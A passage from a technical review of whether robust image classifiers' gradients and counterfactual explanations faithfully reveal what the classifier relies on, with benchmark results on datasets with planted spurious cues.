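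Newer comparisons mostly agree with the early ones. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) studies animal faces, searching for counterfactuals inside an image generator. It reports that a plain gradient search mostly produced adversarial examples with a standard classifier, but could turn a cat into a plausible dog with a robust one. Even with the robust classifier, the search could still drift toward unnatural images.

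*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that changes an image as much as possible while preserving a network's response to it. People and other networks recognised the resulting images significantly better when the original network was robust. The readability of robust networks is therefore not limited to their gradients. These networks seem to be insensitive to changes more like those that people ignore.

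But the resemblance to human vision has limits. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. The overlap was no greater than chance for standard networks and only slightly greater for the most robust ones. A search that starts from a photograph may find a realistic-looking zebra even though the network would also classify a vast number of unnatural images as zebras.

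### Do the steepest pixels predict the class?

None of these comparisons measures whether a readable gradient points to what matters for the label. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, developed a test for this, called DiffROAR:

1. Train a classifier. For every picture, compute the gradient of the score for the predicted label, and rank the pixels by the size of their slopes.
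2. Make one version of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each picture, with the rest set to zero. Make another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent.
3. Train a new network on each version, and measure its accuracy on test pictures masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k).$$

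A positive value means pixels with steep slopes predict the class better than those with shallow slopes. A random ranking gives zero on average. Retraining is necessary because the original network was never trained on pictures with most of their pixels missing, and might fail for that reason alone.

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at $k=10$ |
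| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | Two hidden layers | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Mostly positive |

For the two standard ResNets, the pixels with the steepest slopes were worse predictors of the class than those with the shallowest. Training against larger perturbations increased the score on all four datasets.

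These results favour robust gradients, but the test measures the accuracy of new networks, which may use the remaining pixels differently from the original. The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. If the steepest pixels trace the outline of a horse, a new network could recognise the outline even if the original classifier relied on the colour inside it. Keeping a scattered tenth of the pixels also destroys fine texture, which puts networks that use it at a disadvantage. DiffROAR uses only the size of each slope, but a counterfactual also depends on its direction, so following a gradient could change the right pixels in a misleading way.

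### A block with no information

Shah and colleagues avoided some of these problems by building BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the class information was. One half of each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other half contains a square pattern that is the same in every image. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom half.

Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the square pattern left nearly every prediction unchanged, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the square pattern, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

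The team suspected that the standard gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other pictures, an effect they called feature leakage. To check, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients of standard networks now highlighted only the digit.

A small example shows how leakage can arise. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is $+1$ for class A or $-1$ for class B, and all the others are zero. Adding up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, but the gradient is the same for all five, wherever the informative number is. The smallest change that flips an input from A to B therefore lowers each of the five by slightly more than 0.2, although four of them were zero. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. An optimal standard network of this kind can have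 equally large gradients at every position where the informative part might appear.

Now suppose the classifier ignores any number between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and counts only the amount by which a number goes beyond that range. It still labels every input correctly, but its slope is zero for every number except the informative one. It is also more robust. An attacker who moves every number by 0.35 can flip the simple sum's label, because five such changes add up to 1.75. The second classifier keeps its label, because the informative number stays at 0.65 or more and the others stay within the ignored range. This may be how adversarial training reduces leakage, and Shah and colleagues did find that a network trained against changes of 0.35 highlighted only the informative number.

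In this example, both gradients are accurate. The simple sum would respond to a change at any of the five positions. A standard BlockMNIST network may likewise respond to digit-like strokes drawn over the square, because it has to detect digits in both halves. Its gradient misleads only a viewer who takes it to show what determined the current picture's label. The robust gradient shows that better, at least for the robust network.

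### Later tests of faithfulness

Recent studies have tested the same idea more simply, by removing the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring how quickly accuracy falls. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compares networks trained on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks typically scored higher than standard ones, though they were less accurate on unmodified pictures. A faster fall is not conclusive, however, because the network may simply be more sensitive to missing pixels.

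Robust classifiers do not always have this advantage. In *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vision systems for vehicles, some adversarially trained ResNets had noisy gradient maps and negative faithfulness scores. Heavily pruned networks did better. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful on non-image data.

Some of the readability comes from sparsity, meaning that most slopes are close to zero. For a linear score $w^\top x$, an attacker who can move each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by

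$$\varepsilon\sum_k |w_k|.$$

Training against this attacker penalizes every slope, so small slopes that contribute little to accuracy tend to disappear. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives a related penalty for two-layer networks. In these cases the cleaner map is accurate, because the network has become less sensitive to the other pixels. But adversarial training changed the network, so the map doesn't give a clearer view of the original one.

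### Adding the same function to every score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a more basic objection to reading gradients. Let $f_i(x)$ be the raw score for class $i$, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Now add the same function $g(x)$ to every score. The new probabilities are

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

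which are the old ones. With two classes and scores of 3 and 1, for example, the first class has a probability of 88%. With scores of 103 and 101, it still does.

The gradient of each score does change, from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any smooth function, we could choose one whose gradient looks like a cat and is large enough to dominate every $\nabla f_i$. Every score gradient would then look like a cat, including the one for "lorry", while the classifier gave every picture the same probabilities as before. A readable score gradient therefore does not by itself show what determines the classifier's decisions.

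The cross-entropy loss is different. For class $i$ it is

$$\ell_i=-\log p_i=-f_i+\log\sum_j e^{f_j},$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla\ell_i=-\nabla f_i+\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j .$$

Adding $g$ to every score adds $-\nabla g+\sum_j p_j\nabla g$ to the gradient of the cross-entropy. The two terms cancel because the probabilities sum to 1. PGD usually follows this gradient, as does classifier guidance in diffusion models, so the objection doesn't apply to them. It doesn't apply to the difference between two class scores either, because $g$ cancels.

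It does apply to methods that follow a single raw score. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the gradient of such a score, but report that their results also hold for the cross-entropy. Kaur and colleagues found that following the target's raw score made the pictures from smoothed networks more recognisable than following the cross-entropy did. The raw score can include the effect of features that raise the scores of all classes, such as any clear object in the middle of the picture, so some of the extra recognisability may come from features that don't affect the choice between classes. Another possible reason is that Kaur and colleagues had only a biased estimate of the cross-entropy gradient for smoothed networks.

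In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret make a weaker argument about the loss gradient. Adding a small, rapidly oscillating term, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change each slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but a slope can change by 10. They also note that the loss gradient for a confidently predicted class is close to zero, so noise can dominate it. This is a problem for maps that explain the current label, but less so for a targeted attack, which starts where the target class has a low probability and the loss is high.

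Adversarial training cannot rule out shifted scores. Adding $g$ to a robust classifier's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged on every possible picture, including attacked ones, so the training loss is unchanged too. A ripple of height $\epsilon$ would change the worst-case loss by at most $\epsilon$, so adversarial training does little to discourage one. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) nevertheless cites the argument about shifted scores in support of guiding an image generator with a robust classifier, on the grounds that adversarial training depends on the classifier's gradients and so prevents arbitrary manipulation. Robust classifiers usually have readable gradients in practice, but the paper's reasoning doesn't explain why.

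### An implicit model of the data

If score gradients can be arbitrary, it is surprising that they ever look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that a classifier contains an implicit model of what pictures look like. One can treat its scores as logarithms of unnormalised probabilities and define

$$p(x,\,y=i)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Calculating the probability of each class for a given picture from this formula gives the usual softmax. If all classes are equally common, it also follows that

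$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=i)=\nabla_x f_i(x).$$

The score gradient therefore points toward pictures that are more typical of class $i$ under this implicit model. If the model resembles real data, the gradient should be readable.

In this interpretation, adding the function $g$ multiplies the implicit probability of each picture by $e^{g(x)}$, which changes how plausible the picture is but not which class it belongs to. A classifier could therefore have learned something about the general appearance of photographs that affects its score gradients but not its decisions. Generative helper models have a similar problem, but here the generator is inside the classifier.

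Srinivas and Fleuret tested their hypothesis by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They pushed one network's implicit model closer to the data with score matching, a method that reduces

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x)-\nabla_x\log p_{\text{data}}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

They pushed another network's implicit model away from the data, and trained a third with a penalty on the length of its gradient. They then generated pictures by following each network's score gradients from random starting points, and had a separately trained network label them:

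| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated pictures labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Implicit model pushed away from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Implicit model pushed toward the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |

The gradients also looked least noisy for the last two networks. This supports the hypothesis, although it is unclear why the penalty on gradient length worked better than the training aimed directly at the implicit model. None of the generated pictures looked realistic.

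The two networks with the most readable gradients were less accurate than the ordinary one, so the readability didn't come from better decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that score gradients describe the implicit model rather than the classification, and advised against using them to interpret classifiers.

### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, offers an explanation that fits robust classifiers more directly. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight turn of the subject's head, keep it on the data manifold. Most changes, including nearly all random noise, take it off the manifold. A classifier is off-manifold robust if off-manifold changes affect its output much less than random changes in general.

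This property turns out to be equivalent to having a gradient that lies along the manifold. For a very small random change $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel value, the output changes by about $\nabla f\cdot u$. The average squared change is then $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. If one keeps only the part of $u$ that points off the manifold, it is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}}f\rVert^2$, where $\nabla_{\text{off}}f$ is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Dividing the two gives

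$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}}f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2},$$

which is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. In the earlier linear classifier with one shape input and 10,000 texture inputs, this share is 25/26, or 96%, if only changes to shape count as staying on the manifold. Making the classifier less sensitive to texture would turn its gradient toward shape.

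Adversarial training and similar methods penalise sensitivity in all directions, so it isn't obvious why they should have this effect. The team argues that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell real pictures apart, so reducing it lowers accuracy. The classifier can usually lose sensitivity off the manifold without losing accuracy, because no real pictures lie there. The team doesn't have a rigorous proof that training works this way.

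Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the explanation. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. They also compared each classifier's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the picture, using a measure of visual similarity. As they increased the strength of robust training, the networks passed through three regimes:

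- **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate but still sensitive to changes off the manifold, and its gradients are noisy.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Sensitivity off the manifold has fallen below sensitivity along it, while accuracy is still fairly high. These networks have the most readable gradients.
- **Excessive robustness.** The network also stops responding to changes along the manifold. Its accuracy drops sharply and its gradients become less readable again.

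The pattern was similar for adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a penalty on gradient length. Stronger robust training therefore doesn't always make gradients more readable, so a developer who wants readable gradients has to choose the strength carefully.

The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for the data. The team proved that its gradient responds only to the parts of a picture that carry information about the label. For example, if cats and dogs appear equally often in front of every background, its gradient does not respond to the background. The team also tested a robust network on handwritten digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added to each picture. The network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was larger than for a standard network.

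The main measurement, however, compares the classifier with a diffusion model, not with its own decisions, so a high score means that the gradient fits the data. The team would have had stronger evidence of honesty if they had changed what a robust classifier relies on and shown that the gradient changed accordingly.

### Training for readable gradients

Robust training usually leads to readable gradients, and the reverse is also true. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have readable gradients without showing them any attacked pictures. Their loss was

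$$L_{\text{CE}}(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,t_c(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $t_c(x)$ is the direction they wanted the gradient for class $c$ to have. They tried several sources for this direction. The simplest pointed from the training picture toward one arbitrary picture of class $c$, or toward the average of all pictures in the class. The most elaborate took the difference between a diffusion model's directions with and without the class label.

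The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, were:

| Training | Accuracy on unmodified pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradients toward one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% |
| Gradients toward the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% |
| Gradients copied from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training | 86.8% | 60.8% |

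A larger weight $\lambda$ made the gradients more readable and the network more robust. For a vision transformer, copying the diffusion model's directions raised the accuracy on unmodified pictures from 80.5% to 85.8%, so making gradients readable doesn't always reduce accuracy.

The robustness shows that the new gradients reflected a real change in how the networks behaved under attack. One of the training targets that Ganz and colleagues used suggests why. It was $r_c-x$, where $r_c$ is the average picture of class $c$, and this is exactly the gradient of the score $-\tfrac12\lVert x-r_c\rVert^2$. A classifier with these scores gives each picture the label of the nearest class average. This rule is crude, but a tiny change to a picture seldom affects which average is nearest.

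But Ganz and colleagues chose the directions themselves. A gradient may point toward recognisable cats because the researchers, or a diffusion model, supplied a recognisable cat as the target. It still describes the network that learned from this target, but it doesn't show what a classifier learns from photographs and labels alone.

### A different classifier

A robust classifier's gradient may reveal little about a standard classifier, as an example by Tsipras and colleagues shows. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each barely related to the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of $+0.03$ in one class and $-0.03$ in the other and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages them is right 99.87% of the time. But an attacker can reverse the means by moving each weak feature by 0.06, making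 that classifier wrong 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on these data has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack, so no training method can avoid this trade-off. Classifiers rely on the weak features after ordinary training and on the strong one after adversarial training.

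Both classifiers are linear, so their gradients show exactly which features they use. The robust classifier's gradient contains only the strong feature. A counterfactual made from this gradient would change that feature, which would be an honest explanation of the robust classifier. The same counterfactual would be wrong about the classifier that averages the weak features, which ignores the strong one.

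The example also shows a gap in the account based on the data manifold. The best possible classifier for these data combines all the features, and about 81% of its gradient's squared length comes from the weak ones. Those features are informative about the label, but a person would see them as noise. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju assume that gradients are readable if they highlight only informative parts of the picture. If photographs contain many useful non-robust features, that assumption fails, and the most accurate classifier could have an unreadable gradient.

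On real data, differences in accuracy are a sign that standard and robust classifiers make different decisions. Augustin and colleagues measured accuracy on unmodified pictures for two strengths of adversarial training:

| Dataset | Standard | Weaker adversarial training | Stronger adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.3% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 75.8% | 70.6% |
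| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 96.6% | 95.5% | 93.5% |

The accuracy gap between standard and robust classifiers can be small, especially with weaker robust training. But two classifiers with equal accuracy may still use different features, or use the same features differently. On BlockMNIST, for example, the standard and robust networks had the same accuracy but very different gradients. So when a robust classifier serves as a helper model, its readable gradient is only a source of hypotheses about the standard classifier.

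One experiment seems to contradict this. Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four of their CIFAR-100 networks to explain the ordinary one. They used each gradient to rank the pixels by importance, replaced the least important ones with the picture's average colour, and measured how much accuracy the ordinary network kept. It kept more when the ranking came from either of the two networks with readable gradients than when the ranking came from its own gradient.

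So another network's gradient can be a better guide to which pixels a classifier can do without. But a counterfactual has to show which change to the remaining pixels would alter the label, and the test doesn't show this. A ranking could also do well just by placing the background below the object, so a hand-drawn outline of the object might pass the test despite containing no information about the network.

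## Do the methods find features that were planted on purpose?

A counterfactual can have a good realism score and flip the label without making clear what the classifier relies on. For example, if a smile classifier relies on a copyright tag in the corner of each picture, a method might draw a convincing smile on a serious face and also darken the tag slightly. A developer would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on mouths.

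Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the classifier should rely on. They add a misleading cue to the training pictures of one class, train a classifier on them, and see whether the counterfactuals reveal the cue. They also have to check that the classifier learned it. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, trained a network on pictures in which the cue matched the label 98% of the time, then tested it on pictures in which it matched only half the time. The network got 51.1% right. A network that relied only on the cue would get 50%, so this one had learned almost nothing else. A similar network trained to recognize blond hair, with gender as the cue, got 74.3%, so it must have used other features too.

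### Three misleading cues

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* tests four methods on three datasets with planted features:

- **Tagged faces.** The task is to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs. The team added a small copyright tag to the bottom right corner, and its presence correlates with smiling.
- **Squares.** Each picture shows a small square on a plain background. The correct label depends on whether the square is bright or dark, but in training the brightness of the background usually predicts it too. The background is larger and never moves, so a network learns it more easily.
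- **Tissue.** The task is to recognise tumours in microscope pictures. All the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so a network can learn the hospital's staining instead of the disease.

The methods were SCE, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a faster version of DiME. ACE and DiME use a diffusion model to follow the gradient of the classifier under study, while SCE follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of that classifier.

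Besides the flip rate, the team measured the non-adversarial rate, which is the share of successful flips that also change the prediction of a second classifier. They trained this classifier from new starting weights to reproduce the original's outputs.

They also measured which of two competing features, such as the square and its background, a method changes. The dominant rate is how often the counterfactuals change the stronger feature, divided by how often the classifier follows that feature when the two disagree. If the classifier follows the background in 90% of those pictures, but only 45% of the counterfactuals change the background, the dominant rate is 50%. The rate can exceed 100%.

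The last measure is gain, which depends on whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the repair:

1. Make counterfactuals for the training pictures.
2. Ask a teacher whether each one really shows the new class. The teacher could be a human expert, but in most experiments it is another classifier that doesn't rely on the cue.
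3. If the teacher says no, add the counterfactual to the training set with its original label. For example, a serious face with a darker tag is still a serious face.
4. If the teacher says yes, discard it.
5. Train the classifier further on the enlarged set.

The gain is the share of errors that this removes, measured on pictures in which the cue no longer predicts the label:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{1-\text{accuracy before}} .$$

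An improvement from 50% to 80% accuracy is a gain of 60%.

### Scores on the planted cues

| Dataset and classifier | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces, ResNet-18 | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 86.6% | 8.3% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 69.6% |
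| Tagged faces, vision transformer | ACE | 59.0% | 54.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| | DiME | 90.0% | 15.6% | 87.5% | −0.4% |
| | FastDiME | 75.0% | 10.7% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| | SCE | 66.5% | 63.9% | 100.0% | 30.9% |
| Squares, ResNet-18 | ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| Tissue, ResNet-18 | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
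| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% | −3.8% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 16.3% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% | 22.0% |

On tagged faces with the ResNet-18, DiME flipped 88.5% of labels, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the second copy, or about 11 per 100 pictures. ACE flipped far fewer labels, but more of its flips carried over, about 19 per 100 pictures. SCE flipped 94 per 100, and all of those carried over. SCE's counterfactuals also removed more than two thirds of the errors when used for repair, while DiME's were nearly useless.

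ACE didn't show this weakness on ordinary CelebA faces. On smiles without the tag, it flipped 99.0% of labels and 98.0% of those flips carried over, compared with 81.0% and 92.6% for SCE. These good results didn't predict how ACE would do once the classifier relied on something other than the mouth.

The squares are the clearest test of whether a method finds the planted cue, because the classifier relies on the background. DiME flipped almost a third of the labels there, but its dominant rate was zero, so its successful edits changed something other than the background. ACE's perfect non-adversarial rate is weak evidence because ACE flipped only 3.4% of labels.

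SCE's lead was smaller elsewhere. On the vision transformer it still had the highest gain, but it flipped fewer labels than DiME or FastDiME, and about a third of its flips didn't carry over. On tissue it had the lowest flip rate of the four methods, and its gain was only about 6 points above FastDiME's.

The team also removed SCE's components one at a time on the squares:

| Component removed | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
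|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| Diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 32.8% |
| Smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Limits on the size and area of the edit | 100.0% | 93.6% | 25.8% | 68.7% |
| Rule that each new counterfactual must differ | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

Without the diffusion model, SCE still had a gain of 32.8%, more than any other method achieved on squares with one. Removing the smoothed copy hurt its results more, so a generator alone was not enough on this dataset. But the pictures vary in only four ways (the position of the square, its brightness and the brightness of the background), so this may not hold for photographs.

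Removing the limits on the edit also shows that the non-adversarial rate can be high even when most counterfactuals don't mainly change the feature that the classifier relied on. SCE still flipped every label, and 93.6% of the flips carried over to the second network, but the dominant rate fell to 25.8%.

### Does a flip have to carry over?

A low non-adversarial rate doesn't prove that a counterfactual is dishonest either, because the second copy may lack a quirk of the original. The copy will probably pick up a quirk that affects many of the original's outputs on the training pictures, but not one that those pictures never trigger. The ResNet-18 networks in these tests had learned from other photographs before the team trained them on faces. If one of them still responded to text because of its earlier training, a copy trained only on untagged faces might not, and a counterfactual with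 text would then count as adversarial. A developer whose system will receive pictures with text would want to see that counterfactual.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose the copy is trained on the exact scores of the linear classifier with one shape input and 10,000 texture inputs. With enough pictures, the copy would recover every weight. The smallest perturbation that flips the copy would then also flip the original. This perturbation is mostly texture, although the original hardly relies on texture for real images.

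Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that an adversarial pattern would get a perfect non-adversarial rate if it fooled every classifier trained on the same data. If the pattern also fooled the network that measures which features changed, it could score well on the other automatic measures too.

SCE has another advantage on this measure because it searches with one distilled copy and is evaluated with another. Distillation probably preserves and loses the same things in both copies. Still, more of ACE's flips carried over on ordinary smiles, even though ACE uses no distilled copy.

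### Judging counterfactuals by repair

Gain is less exposed to these problems because its final measurement, the repaired classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures, doesn't involve the second copy. If a counterfactual adds only faint noise, the classifier may learn to ignore the noise with further training, but it will still rely on the planted cue.

Non-adversarial rate (the share of flips that carry over) and gain can rank methods very differently. When Zeid and Bender planted a link between blond hair and gender in CelebA, DiME had a much lower non-adversarial rate than SCE (19.5% against 98.9%) but a higher gain (21.7% against 15.0%). On tissue, their own method had a lower non-adversarial rate than SCE (75.8% against 95.3%) but more than twice the gain (47.9% against 22.2%). They suggest that their method's generator helped because it had learned from more varied data. If so, gain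 partly measures the quality of the generated training pictures.

Training a classifier on perturbed pictures with their original labels is a form of adversarial training, which can change the features the classifier uses. Bender and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the classifier learns nothing from edits without visible meaning, and that gain is immune to such edits as a result. The training is unlikely to remove a large, obvious cue such as a bright background, but it could affect a fainter one.

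Gain also depends on how many usable counterfactuals a method produces. ACE flipped only 3.4% of the squares classifier's labels, so it could hardly have improved that classifier, and we can infer little about its few counterfactuals from its gain of zero. The repair also discards every counterfactual that changes the correct feature, so gain doesn't rise when a method correctly shows that a classifier uses the mouth.

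When the teacher is a classifier, a change can be useful for repair even if no person would notice it. A high gain is therefore evidence that the counterfactuals contain the cue, but not that a person could see it. The gain is also measured over hundreds of pictures together, so any one of them could still mislead a viewer.

### Retests in 2026

Sidney Bender, the lead author of SCE, is also an author of every later paper cited here that tests these methods on planted cues, so none of the retests is fully independent. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared ways of repairing classifiers when data are scarce and the misleading cue is very strong. Repair with counterfactuals improved accuracy most consistently. But all the counterfactuals were made with SCE, so the study can't show whether ACE or DiME would have done as well.

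Two other papers reran all four methods on squares, with these gains:

| Method | 2025 tests | January 2026 | October 2026, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8% ± 38.8 |
| DiME | 9.3% | 0.0% | 69.1% ± 3.5 |
| FastDiME | −3.3% | 8.8% | 66.3% ± 7.4 |
| SCE | 93.4% | 88.8% | 90.6% ± 1.0 |

SCE's gain barely changed, but DiME went from nearly useless to removing more than two thirds of the errors. ACE's spread is as large as its average, as would happen if, for example, two runs removed 78% of the errors and the other two removed none. The low gains in the earlier tests are therefore weak evidence that ACE and DiME cannot expose the background. In October, Bender and colleagues also ran the older methods with their published default settings, which may not suit small artificial pictures.

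For SCE, the share of pictures with a flip that carried over varied much more than the gain. This share was about 96% in the 2025 tests, 36.0% in Bender and Morik's and 92.1% in October. DiME's share in October was only 8.0%, but its gain was still 69.1%. Bender and colleagues note that a few good counterfactuals may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset. Further training might also remove some errors by itself. Repeating it with unaltered pictures would show how much the counterfactuals contributed.

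On faces and tissue, the October results were closer to the earlier ones. DiME's flips carried over for about half of the tissue pictures, but its gain was −3.9%. SCE gained 23.4% for blond hair and 22.2% on tissue. Its flips for blond hair carried over for 96.5% of pictures, but a random, unfiltered sample showed that it often painted masks and textures onto the faces. Bender and colleagues describe these as edits without visible meaning that happen to fool several networks. In the 2025 paper, SCE had removed a "smiling" label by outlining a face in black without touching the smile. The team presented this as a second strategy that the classifier used. Real photographs with dark outlines could help decide between the two interpretations.

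Both 2026 papers also tested a new method, DiDAE, which never uses the classifier's gradient. It describes a picture with a large pretrained network, changes that description along one direction, such as hair colour, and has a diffusion model draw the result. A linear approximation of the classifier determines which way to move. In October, DiDAE had a lower gain than SCE on squares (77.0%) but a higher one for blond hair (35.5%) and on tissue (35.0%, though results varied widely between runs).

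However, the comparison on squares and faces gives DiDAE an advantage, because Bender and colleagues built its directions from labelled features. For squares, these features included the background, and for faces they were just hair colour and gender. DiDAE was therefore given a short list that included the planted cue, while the gradient-following methods had to find the cue among all possible changes to the picture. The tissue result is fairer because DiDAE's directions there came from unlabelled data.

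### Three conditions for fidelity

Bender and colleagues also define what these measures are meant to approximate. For a picture $x$ and a classifier whose boundary near $x$ mainly faces in the direction $w$, they call a counterfactual $\tilde x$ faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a realistic picture.
2. All realistic pictures very close to it also get the new label.
3. The change points along $w$, so that $|\cos(x-\tilde x,\,w)|\approx 1$.

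The second condition excludes flips that a tiny further change would undo. It doesn't guarantee that the classifier relies on the changed feature, because a search can push an irrelevant change far enough past the boundary.

The first and third conditions can conflict. In the linear example, the smallest perturbation points along $w$, so it meets the third condition perfectly even though it is mostly texture. Changing shape alone would be a more honest explanation there, but that change has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{26}\approx 0.20$ with $w$. The adversarial perturbation therefore scores higher on the third condition when that condition is measured in pixels.

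The conflict disappears if the direction refers to meaningful features and accounts for how much they vary in real pictures. Bender and colleagues do something similar. They can't check the conditions directly for photographs, so they use a separate network to measure changes in two known features, such as hair colour and gender. But this works only when the experimenter already knows which features to measure.

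### Planting a cue in ImageNet

The October paper also planted a cue in ordinary photographs. Fireboats often spray jets of water, and lifeboats usually don't. A linear classifier that used a pretrained network's features told the two apart almost perfectly, so Bender and colleagues made the jet more important by retraining the classifier only on photographs of fireboats with a jet and lifeboats without one.

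They then used DiDAE to search a public dictionary of 6,144 visual features. For each candidate feature, they edited photographs and counted an edit only if it flipped the real classifier and a second check confirmed that the intended feature had changed. The water jet ranked first. The linear approximation predicted 444 flips for it, 109 of the finished pictures flipped the real classifier, and 92 passed both checks. Another feature had 309 predicted flips, but only 4 edits passed. Testing the finished pictures on the real classifier therefore changed the ranking considerably.

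After repair, accuracy on photographs without a jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, which confirms that the cue had caused some of the errors. But the team had made the search easier by using the dictionary's own water-jet feature to select the training photographs, so the dictionary was certain to contain the cue. The classifier was 95.5% accurate on average before the repair, so it can't have relied on the jet alone.

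### A classifier with random weights

Cone projection drew recognisable features of the target class even for a random classifier, and *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* also measured how often this happened. The random network gave none of the pictures the intended label, but five trained classifiers gave that label to between 14% and 23% of them. Without the robust helper, the trained classifiers' share fell to between 0% and 4%.

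The same experiments give a rough idea of how much a trained target contributes. The table shows how often another network recognised the intended class, averaged over six pairs of similar classes with 50 photographs each:

| Target | Judge | Target without helper | Random network with helper | Target with helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | ConvNeXt | 28% | 17% | 64% |
| Swin transformer | AlexNet | 11% | 23% | 41% |
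| ConvNeXt | Swin transformer | 20% | 14% | 54% |
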